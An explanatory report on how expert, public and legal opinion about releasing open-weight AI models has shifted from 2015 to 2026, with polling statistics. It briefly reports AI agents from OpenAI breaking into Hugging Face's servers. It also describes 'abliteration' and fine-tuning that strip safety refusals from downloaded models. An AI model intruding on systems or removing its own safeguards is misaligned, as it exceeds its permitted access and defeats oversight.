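# How Opinion on Releasing Open AI Models Shifts, and Whether the Shifts Can Be Predicted

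## What releasing a model means, and what counts as a consensus about it

A trained AI model that writes text or code is a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, so its developer has to decide who gets them. The American company Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models to itself and sells access, which makes Claude a closed model. Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026, is an open-weight model because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets anyone download the weights.

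Developers, researchers and governments have argued since about 2015 over whether the weights of powerful models should be public, and several have changed course. OpenAI and Alibaba each published leading models and later withheld newer ones. The US government wrote safety rules for advanced AI in 2023 and repealed them in 2025. Tracking these changes requires being clear about what counts as a release and whose opinion is said to have changed.

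### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the range between a secret model and a public one into six levels, using systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022. Most of the levels have a clear example today.

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists, which makes current examples hard to name. Solaiman's were Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, and Google's image generator Imagen. Two Claude models dropped to roughly this level for a time in June 2026, when Anthropic switched them off for every customer.
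- Staged: the developer lets the system out in steps and watches for harm in between. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months. The nearest current case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, selected organisations can use it for defensive security work, while the general public cannot.
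- Hosted: people type into a website or an app and get answers back. ChatGPT is the familiar example.
- Programming interface (API): outside programmers connect their own software to the model, which still runs on the developer's machines. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way. Alibaba does so with Qwen4-Max, at $1.50 per million input tokens (fragments of words), as reported by Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.
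- Downloadable: anyone can copy the weights, but the developer keeps back other parts, such as the training data. Kimi K3 belongs here.
- Fully open: weights, code, training data and documentation are all public. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, gives this description to Olmo, from the research institute Ai2.

A developer can also restrict who gets access at several of these levels, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works reasonably well on the developer's own servers, where the developer can revoke an account, but much less well for downloads, because an approved user can share the file. Staged release can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

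Only the last level is open source in the strict sense, which requires enough of the code and data for outsiders to study the model and rebuild it. James Landay, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), calls a release of weights alone "open distribution" and points out that it doesn't let outsiders trace how the training data shaped the model. Everyday usage is looser. A CBS News explainer treats a model as open source if its source code is public, and on that basis says that Kimi can be both open-weight and open source. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) finds no single accepted definition of "open". This matters when measuring opinion, because two people who both favour "open-source AI" may have different things in mind.

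### What changes once the weights are out

Most of the disagreement is about the step from offering access to a model on the developer's servers to letting people download its weights. Before that step, the developer can still withdraw the model. Afterwards it cannot, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that open-weight models "come with no undo button". On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A similar order could not have removed Kimi K3 from the machines of people who had already downloaded it.

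Both camps accept that a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are released. In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions on open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter concedes that developers lose control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign it, and he made the same point about withdrawal in his reply three days later.

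The developer also loses safeguards. A closed model is protected both by training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring on the developer's servers, which can lead to a ban. A downloaded model comes without the monitoring, and whoever holds the weights can remove the trained refusals by training the model further or editing the weights directly. One such procedure is called "abliteration". Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, says that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 results for the word on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, though many of these may be variants of the same few models. Users can also weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident through well-meaning further training, as research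 cited by Özcan and colleagues found.

Licence terms are a weak safeguard. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better because users then have less to unlock. Ding and Anderson describe Tencent and Moonshot reducing the offensive hacking ability of their models before release in late 2026, though a safety specialist they quote warns that no method removes the risk completely. Users may remove a model's guardrails after release, so it is sensible that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, now requires tests without them before it publishes the weights of its stronger models.

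Users gain the control that a developer gives up by releasing a model. A company that runs a model on its own hardware can adapt it to its own work and keep its data in-house. It pays for computing power rather than for each request, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. The Legal 500 lists cost, control of data and independence from foreign or dominant providers among the reasons for adoption, and notes that Canada's 2026 AI strategy makes a similar case. The lack of safeguards can also be useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on closed models had misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attack.

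These gains are limited for very large models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is far too large to run on an ordinary computer. A firm that rents machines from a cloud provider to run it depends on a supplier again, though it can move the model to another provider.

The disagreement is more about what these facts imply than about the facts themselves. In their letter, the companies argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that a model becomes safer when many outsiders examine it. Amodei thinks the reverse is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He still opposes a ban on open weights and calls harmless open models "a public good", but he wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Much therefore depends on marginal risk,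 the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

### Four things that go by the name of consensus

A claim that "the consensus has shifted" on open models can refer to what developers do, what experts say, what the public tells pollsters, or what the law permits, and each of these requires different evidence.

Developer practice is the easiest to observe, since a release has a date and either includes the weights or does not. Practice can differ from the positions developers sign. OpenAI signed the July letter, but the models behind ChatGPT are closed, and Brookings uses them as a standard example of closed models.

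Surveys, reports and open letters record expert opinion, but sometimes experts have no consensus. Solaiman cites a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. About half held professionals responsible for the later misuse of systems those professionals had released.

Evidence of public opinion comes from polls, and the answers depend heavily on how questions are worded and on whether respondents had already thought about the issue.

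Law is what a government forbids or requires, which can differ from what its officials want. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. In early August the framework still exempted open-weight models, but officials told companies they were considering including them, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The administration had also weighed sanctions against Chinese developers of open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Official attitudes had hardened, but American developers were still as free as before to publish their weights.

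These measures moved in opposite directions in January 2025, when law and practice loosened while experts' attention was going to the dangers. Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order in which Joe Biden had set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, so American law became more permissive. Practice became more open when DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model that "surprised the world" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The International AI Safety Report, published the same month with contributions from experts nominated by some 30 countries, gave a chapter to the risks of open-weight models. The report reviews evidence and does not record a vote, so it is only a rough gauge of what experts thought.

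### Reversals, conversions and newcomers

A reversal occurs when a person, company, government or majority that favoured wider release comes to favour restriction, or the other way round. Alibaba made a limited reversal in November 2026 when it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, after publishing those of earlier flagships. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company also promised smaller versions of the series soon, so the change covers its best model and not open weights in general.

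DeepSeek is a harder case. The Chinese news report *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, from IT之家, describes a three-level risk policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026. DeepSeek may release the weights of any model weaker than the best existing open-weight model. A model that matches or beats that one but falls short of the world's best needs a risk analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval, and DeepSeek must consider releasing it in stages. A model at the world frontier stays closed unless DeepSeek can show and document a sufficient margin of safety. If DeepSeek withholds a model under this policy in 2027, it will only be applying a change it made in 2026. Similarly, a researcher who always said "publish until the models become dangerous" and now opposes a release still holds the same principle, and has reached a new conclusion because the models changed.

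The share of a group that favours open release can fall because members change their minds (conversion) or because people who already disagreed join the group (a change of membership). For example, if 70 of 100 researchers favour open release and 100 newcomers join, of whom 30 favour it, support drops from 70% to 50% even though nobody has changed their mind.

In general, let *p* be the original share in favour, *p′* the later share among the original members, *q* the share among newcomers, and *w* the fraction of the enlarged group that the original members make up. If nobody leaves, then

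change in support = *w*(*p′* − *p*) + (1 − *w*)(*q* − *p*)

The first term is conversion and the second is membership. In the example, *w* is 0.5 and *p′* equals *p*, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7), a fall of 20 percentage points. Two polls of different samples show only the total change. To separate the terms, a researcher has to question the same people twice, or at least ask how long each has been in the field.

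The distinction between conversion and membership matters for forecasting because arguments and incidents drive the first, while hiring, investment and publicity drive the second. The two obvious counts in this debate do not separate them. About two dozen companies published the July 2026 letter. It had 235 signatories when Willison (2026) described it on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*, and Microsoft counted more than 270 a day later. The list grew quickly, but a late signature does not show that the signer once held a different view. Solaiman's record of releases has the same ambiguity. Language models became more closed after GPT-2, and the number of closed systems rose sharply after 2021. This happened partly because OpenAI changed its own practice and partly because large companies arrived with closed models, while small groups founded on openness, such as EleutherAI,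 continued to publish everything.

### Turning points, 2015–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI begins as a non-profit laboratory that intends to share its research |
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four stages over nine months |
| 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API, without the weights |
| 2022 | The weights of Stable Diffusion leak 12 days after its hosted release |
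| July 2023 | Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2 and allows commercial use |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on the safety of advanced AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes the weights of its reasoning model R1 |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds the Biden order |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 appears, and American companies sign a letter defending open weights |
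| October 2026 | China's Ministry of Commerce proposes an export ban on AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks |
| November 2026 | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek sets safety conditions for publishing the weights of its strongest models |

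## What the public says about open models, and how far polls can be trusted

Pollsters have asked Americans about most parts of AI policy, but very rarely about the release of weights. Only two polls with published figures appear to have asked about it directly, one in September 2023 and the other probably in May 2024. In both, more people opposed publishing powerful models than supported it. The same organisation, which argues for caution about AI, was behind both polls and changed the question between them.

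### The polls that asked directly

That organisation is the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank. TIME describes it as a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path", and AI Impacts, a research group that has collected polls on AI, calls it a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online for the AI Policy Institute from 2 to 6 September 2023. 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it, and the remaining 30% took neither side, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The institute's announcement, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, does not include the question. In a note at the end, the institute explains that it simplified the wording, making it somewhat less precise, because most respondents would not know what a model's weights are.

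The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* includes the full wording of its question. It polled 1,053 people on web panels on 3 May, most likely in 2024 (the document gives no year), with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Respondents first read a definition of open-source models as ones with public code that anybody may use or change. They then read that supporters say publication "democratizes AI" by spreading its power and benefits widely instead of leaving them with a handful of organisations, and that opponents say the models are becoming dangerous and "bad actors could use these models to build biological weapons, spread propaganda and more". When then asked "Should we open source powerful AI models?", 15% answered yes, 56% no, and 29% did not know. Among Republicans, 74% answered no, compared with 48% of Democrats and 48% of independents.

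Two later polls by the institute add little. TIME reported on a poll of 1,040 people from late June 2024 and wrote that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave neither a figure nor the question's wording. The January 2025 poll of 1,228 people, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines*, did not ask directly about open-sourcing. It repeated word for word a question from the May survey about making it illegal to export powerful models to China and other potential adversaries. Of the indirect questions, this one comes closest to asking about open release, since a developer cannot publish a model for the whole world and also keep it from China. Support for the ban was 64% in May and 63% in January. But open source comes up only at the end of the argument against the ban, as something that enforcement might threaten, and many respondents probably answered without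 considering it.

No representative poll on open-weight or Chinese models appears to have followed the July 2026 dispute over whether Washington should restrict them. The closest is an online poll that CGTN, the Chinese state's international broadcaster, published at the end of that month. *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026) reports that 89.6% of participants agreed that AI models can develop quickly only through open use, and 82.1% agreed that limiting open models in the name of national security or intellectual property ultimately harms the whole AI ecosystem. The 4,717 participants came across the poll on CGTN's foreign-language platforms and chose to answer within 24 hours, so the results describe CGTN's audience at most.

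### What the 2026 polls measured instead

Pollsters asked a great deal about AI in 2026, and it is tempting to read a view on open weights into the answers.

Large majorities want the government to check advanced models before release. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 68% preferred a formal safety review, which the question likened to the approval of new drugs, and 20% preferred light-touch oversight that relies on the companies' own tests. Pollsters without the institute's agenda find much the same, so its leanings do not explain this result. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 79% of the 1,202 adults questioned by the University of Maryland in the summer of 2025 supported government certification of AI. No independent pollster appears to have repeated the open-source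 question in the same way.

Someone who wants every advanced model tested may still be content for the developer to publish the weights once the model passes. Dario Amodei's position is close to this.

Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults in mid-September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and found that people would rather slow development than stop it. When Quinnipiac University offered more options, 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful systems until someone can assess their safety, 30% wanted to pause it, 14% would keep the current pace and 5% would speed up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين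 يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

These questions concern how fast companies build new models, not who should hold the models that already exist. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. A person who distrusts those companies could well want them to slow down and also want them to lose exclusive control of their models' weights.

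Polls about China are even harder to interpret. Quinnipiac found that 69% think it is important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI. In the AP-NORC poll slightly under half did, but that figure counts only people who called it "extremely" or "very" important. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which respondents were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Many people also have no view. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% were unsure how AI would affect American competition with China.

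Even people who firmly want to beat China could disagree about whether American developers should release their models' weights. Some might want the weights kept secret so that Chinese companies cannot build on them, while others might want them published so that the rest of the world does not come to depend on Kimi and Qwen.

### Developers and other people who use the models

Unlike the public, software developers lean in favour of open-source AI in the survey run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. However, Y Combinator surveyed founders in its own network and cited the result in a letter defending access to such models. Founders may also use these models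 because they are cheap, which doesn't show what they think developers ought to publish.

Responses to public consultations lean the same way. Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support* found that most people and organisations who commented on one consultation thought the benefits of open models were worth the risks. Nearly all the organisations that wanted a ban or severe restrictions were non-profits concerned with AI safety. People who comment usually have a stake in the outcome, so their comments are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

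The obvious explanation for the gap is that developers benefit directly from open models, which they can adapt and run on their own machines. For most other people, the benefit is abstract and the danger of a biological weapon is easy to picture. Part of the gap may also come from how the questions were worded. The AI Policy Institute asked about "powerful" models and mentioned weapons, whereas a developer asked about open-source AI may think of the coding tool on their laptop. Many of the favourable comments in the consultation also came from people who thought the most advanced models should start out closed. Nobody appears to have asked both groups the same question, so the size of the gap is unknown.

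### Framing, and answers from people with no opinion

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of public opinion research for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how a question is framed, whom the pollster samples and when. A framing effect occurs when people answer differently because a pollster describes the same choice in different terms.

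*What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) describes a July 2024 poll in which respondents preferred keeping Americans safe from AI to keeping the country ahead of China, by 15 points. The pollsters then recast the choice as one between more secure models, presented as a defence against Chinese competition, and less secure models, presented as a possible safeguard for free speech. With this wording, respondents favoured keeping advanced AI from China by 43 points. The article infers that few voters agree with the free-speech argument for open-source AI, but respondents may simply have disliked the sound of "less secure".

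The alternatives a poll offers matter at least as much as the description. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. When the alternative was no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety measures. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 57% to 38%, in support for banning a local data centre once the alternative came with safeguards. It also reports that a majority supported government oversight under all eight wordings, though support ranged from 59% to 78%.

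No one has run such a test on the open-source question. In the May survey, respondents could say only that "we" should or should not open-source powerful models. They could not choose publication after testing or a staged release, and some of the 56% who said no might have preferred one of these. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because respondents had just read that terrorists could use powerful American models in cyber and biological attacks.

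Some respondents have no opinion until the pollster asks, then make one up on the spot, perhaps from a word in the question or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Questions about release policy are likely to produce them because they concern a technical object that most people have never heard of. Dreksler and colleagues note that many surveys assume respondents are familiar with AI and never measure what they know.

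A "don't know" option lets such people avoid choosing a side, and about 30% took neither side in each of the two direct polls. Without that option, they have to pick an answer. When the AI Policy Institute's May survey asked whether AI progress should be faster or slower, and allowed only those two answers, 83% said slower. When it asked whether stopping or significantly slowing progress would be a good thing, and also recorded "not sure", only 50% agreed. The gap is partly because the second statement is stronger, but the lack of a "not sure" answer in the first question probably explains some of it too.

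Headlines often leave out the undecided. The September 2023 result could accurately be reported as "Voters oppose open sourcing by two to one" or as "fewer than half of voters oppose open sourcing." Dreksler and colleagues give a British example, in which 28% of adults thought AI had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the reverse. Reporting only that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one would leave out the largest group, the 43% who thought the risks and benefits were equal.

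Asking people the same question twice can reveal weak opinions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed the same people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for new data centres nearby, where 1 means people kept the same relative positions and 0 means no relation. Some people will have changed their minds, so not all of the mismatch is noise. But a nearby data centre is far more familiar than a file of model weights, so answers about weights would probably be less stable.

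### Whether opinion has moved

Suppose one poll of 1,000 people finds 50% against open weights, and another a year later finds 53%. Each pollster happened to reach certain people and would have got a slightly different result from others. For two independent random samples, a change must exceed

*d* = 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

before it stands out from this sampling noise at the 95% level. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares in the two polls, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people. With shares near 0.5 and 1,000 people in each poll, each fraction under the root is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. They add up to 0.0005, the square root of which is about 0.0224, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. If opinion had stayed exactly the same, a gap that large would turn up by chance in about one pair of polls in twenty. The rise from 50% to 53% could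 easily be chance. For a change of two points to stand out, each poll would need about 4,800 people.

Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters count some respondents more heavily to make up for groups they failed to reach. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer survey, meaning the variance is 1.67 times that of a simple random sample. If both polls have that design effect, the threshold rises from 4.4 to about 5.7 points. The formula also assumes random sampling, but of 112 AI opinion studies that Dreksler and colleagues examined for their sampling methods, only 18% used it, and 43% recruited people online without any quotas or adjustments.

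Between the two direct polls, opposition to open-sourcing rose from 47% to 56% and support fell from 23% to 15%. Both changes exceed the polls' combined margin of error of about 5.9 points, √(3.2² + 4.9²), so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain them. But the institute had also reworded the question and drawn a different kind of sample, and a change of wording can easily shift an answer by nine points. The two polls therefore don't establish a trend in either direction, and both are too old to reflect events in 2025 and 2026, including Kimi K3.

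Responses to the export question, which did keep its wording, changed by one point between May 2024 and January 2025. The combined margin of error is about 6 points, so opinion could have shifted by several points without the polls detecting it.

In a longer run of polls, the institute also asked which goal of AI policy matters more, keeping the technology out of the wrong hands or spreading its benefits. It reworded the options between polls, so the results don't form a single consistent series.

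| Date | Restrictive option | Permissive option | Restrictive | Permissive | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (probable year) | Keep dangerous models from bad actors | Provide AI's benefits to everyone | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| January 2025 | Keep powerful models from America's enemies | Let developers innovate and bring benefits to the public | 52% | 27% | 21% |
| June 2026 | Keep powerful AI from America's enemies and maintain America's strategic advantage | Let developers innovate and bring benefits to the public | 71% | 17% | 12% |

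Measured support for the restrictive option fell 14 points and then rose 19, but the polls are not directly comparable. The second version of the question dropped the word "dangerous," the third added "strategic advantage," and the last poll covered only likely voters. Some of the later rise may be real, but these figures cannot show how much.

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same question each time, ideally of the same people. The Annenberg center asked about new data centres in both of its 2026 surveys, and 1,241 people answered both times. Opposition rose from 49% to 61%, and the 95% interval for the rise, 6.9 to 16.6 points, is well above zero. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, but the interval of −2.1 to 7.2 is compatible with no change. Because the center followed individuals, it could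 tell that the rise in opposition to data centres came from people changing their answers and not from a different mix of respondents. Tracing the effect of a single incident would require daily measurement. Nobody appears to have asked the same panel about open weights more than once.

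## How expert opinion moved from 2015 to 2026

Specialists have argued in print about releasing AI since December 2015, so their reasons are much easier to trace than the public's. It is still hard to say how many of them held each view at any time. In 2015 they disagreed about whether AI research should be open at all. By 2026 they were arguing mostly about which models a developer may publish, what checks must come first, and who decides.

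### Code and ideas, 2015–2017

When OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory, they argued that openness would make AI safer. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, its co-chairs, told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs spread among many people would be safer than one very powerful AI. Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, and that their many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor.

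The blogger Scott Alexander answered within days, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought nobody knew how to keep a superintelligent machine under anyone's control, so a villain with an AI was the wrong thing to worry about. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The best hope is that the most capable researchers all join Dr. Good and get far enough ahead to test the AI and still finish first. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and switch the machine on.

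Alexander stated the two assumptions behind this argument. The first was that a "hard takeoff" was a real possibility, meaning that AI could go from animal-level to far beyond human intelligence within weeks or months. That would leave no long period in which many people had comparable AIs and could keep one another in check. The second was that AI is difficult to control, so a hastily built system could easily pursue something its makers never intended. He conceded that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and AIs were easy to control, since the main danger would then be one company or person holding all the power. But he thought that danger was far smaller than extinction, and pointed out that governments have ways to deal with monopolies.

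Bill Hibbard, who was promoting a petition for transparency in AI, disputed the speed. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing resources. If he was right, a careless person who had the plans but no data centre could do little with them. Not everyone who worried about AI risk sided with Alexander. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described disagreement both within and outside the AI safety community, and considered the fear of concentrated power justified.

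In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that he knew of no earlier academic work on the question. He judged the short-term effects of openness differently from the long-term ones.

For the short term, Bostrom asked whether openness speeds up AI progress and whether faster progress is desirable. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so publishing them spreads current techniques quickly. A general rule that forced every developer to publish might discourage investment, but one laboratory's decision to be more open would probably speed up progress a little. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm for some time, mainly through economic benefits.

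For the long term, he was more concerned with how far the leading developer was ahead of its rivals. If making an advanced AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, the leader can do that work and still come first only if it is more than six months ahead. Openness shortens the lead by giving rivals the same algorithms. A safety method that slows the AI down raises the same problem, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept the handicap.

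Openness also increases the number of rivals close behind, and it takes only one of them to go ahead without safeguards. For example, if each of *n* rivals would independently do so with probability *r*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 5%, the chance is 5% for one rival and about 40% for ten.

Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and a laboratory's goals, and he did not conclude that secrecy was best. He argued that openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. Openness could also bring AI sooner, which people who give priority to those alive today have a reason to want, since almost 1% of the population dies each year. But he doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain one another, partly because developers who share code may also share its flaws.

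He also saw that the effect of openness depends on what is scarce. Once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. If computing power is the bottleneck, openness leaves the advantage with those who are already rich and powerful. If the bottleneck is a final insight, a small group could add it to others' published work and win. In 2017 he considered it unclear which bottleneck would apply.

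Alexander and Bostrom worried less about weights than about source code, algorithms and research ideas, which then seemed to be what a rival would need. Someone who opposed publishing algorithms in 2015 and accepts open weights in 2026 has not necessarily changed their mind, because the two positions are about releasing different things.

### GPT-2 and the first survey

The debate shifted to trained models in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) describes a research community that has strong norms of openness and "appears divided". Some researchers supported the decision, but many prominent ones criticised it publicly. One of them, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way of creating hype.

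A survey that autumn gives some idea of what researchers more broadly thought. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Each respondent was shown three of seven parts of a research project, such as the code or the training data, and rated the importance of sharing each on a six-step scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Among those asked, 84% chose the top rating for a general description of the methods, but only 22% did for the trained model.

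So even in 2019, few researchers thought that publishing a model was an absolute duty. The other 78% could still favor sharing, because the next answer down the scale was that researchers need a very strong reason not to share. On average, respondents thought that developers should be encouraged but not required to share models, code and data. Most respondents (59%) also agreed that institutions should discuss the ethical implications of risky work before publishing it. Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or thought it deserved higher priority.

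### The case against open weights in 2023, and the reply

By 2023 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4 and Meta was giving away Llama 2, so experts had real examples of both policies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) collects some of the strongest statements against open release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called open release "sheer catastrophe". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expected it to be obvious to everyone within a few years that open-sourcing AI is unwise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called the regulation of open-source AI the most important unresolved near-term issue, though regulation does not necessarily mean a ban. Other observers suspected a commercial motive for keeping models closed, since companies had become secretive around the time their models became worth money.

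*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and 20 colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed case, and its claim was narrower than Yudkowsky's. The paper accepted that openness had done more good than harm so far, and that existing models arguably fell short of the most extreme dangers. But it argued that some models in the near future would be so dangerous that they should not be published, "at least not initially".

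Much of their argument is a comparison with ordinary software. When programmers publish code, outsiders find flaws, the programmers fix them and users install the fix, so defenders usually gain more than attackers. Seger and her co-authors gave reasons to expect the opposite with very capable models. Attackers can disable the safeguards and train the model for new harmful tasks. Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and the developer may have no simple fix. Even when there is one, nobody can make users install it, and attackers have good reason not to.

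They also argued that developers can get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, though they admitted that these methods have shortcomings. Developers can give auditors and researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get, and they can give outsiders a say in decisions about a model without giving them a copy of it. They wanted a rigorous risk assessment before any release of a highly capable model, including tests of how others might alter it, and they wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

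Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the best-known reply on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The signatories of its joint statement on AI safety and openness included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher. They accepted that people can misuse open models, but argued that people can misuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

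The two texts disagree less than they appear to. Mozilla's signatories rejected the idea that tight private control is the only protection against large-scale harm, but Seger and her co-authors had not claimed that it was. The two sides disagreed about whether scrutiny still helps defenders more than attackers when the thing published is a capable model. Neither could settle that in 2023 because the models in question did not exist yet.

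### What experts told a survey in 2023

A few months before these texts appeared, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI surveyed experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. Of these, 25 worked at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The survey called these companies "AGI labs" because they aim to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated 50 statements about what such companies should do, three of which were about release.

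| Statement | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 49.0% | 43.1% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Do not open-source powerful models unless the developer can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe | 56.9% | 27.5% | 2.0% | 13.7% | 0% |
| Strongly consider deploying powerful models only through an API | 45.1% | 31.4% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

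In total, 92.2% supported staged deployment, 84.3% opposed open-sourcing without a demonstration of safety, and 76.5% wanted companies to consider offering access only through an API.

Support of 84.3% was ordinary for this survey, in which the average statement had the support of 85.2% of respondents. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement throughout. Opposition to the statement on open-sourcing was unusually high, with 13.7% of respondents (seven people) disagreeing, compared with an average of 4.6%. The API statement also had softer wording than the others, since it was that companies should "strongly consider" a practice rather than adopt it.

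The open-sourcing statement is also conditional, so someone who thinks today's open models are safe could agree with it and still support their release. It measures whether respondents think developers should have to show that a release is safe before making it.

Business interest does not obviously explain the answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average score for the open-sourcing statement was 1.24 among company staff, 1.36 among academics and 1.27 in civil society. But the groups were small, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

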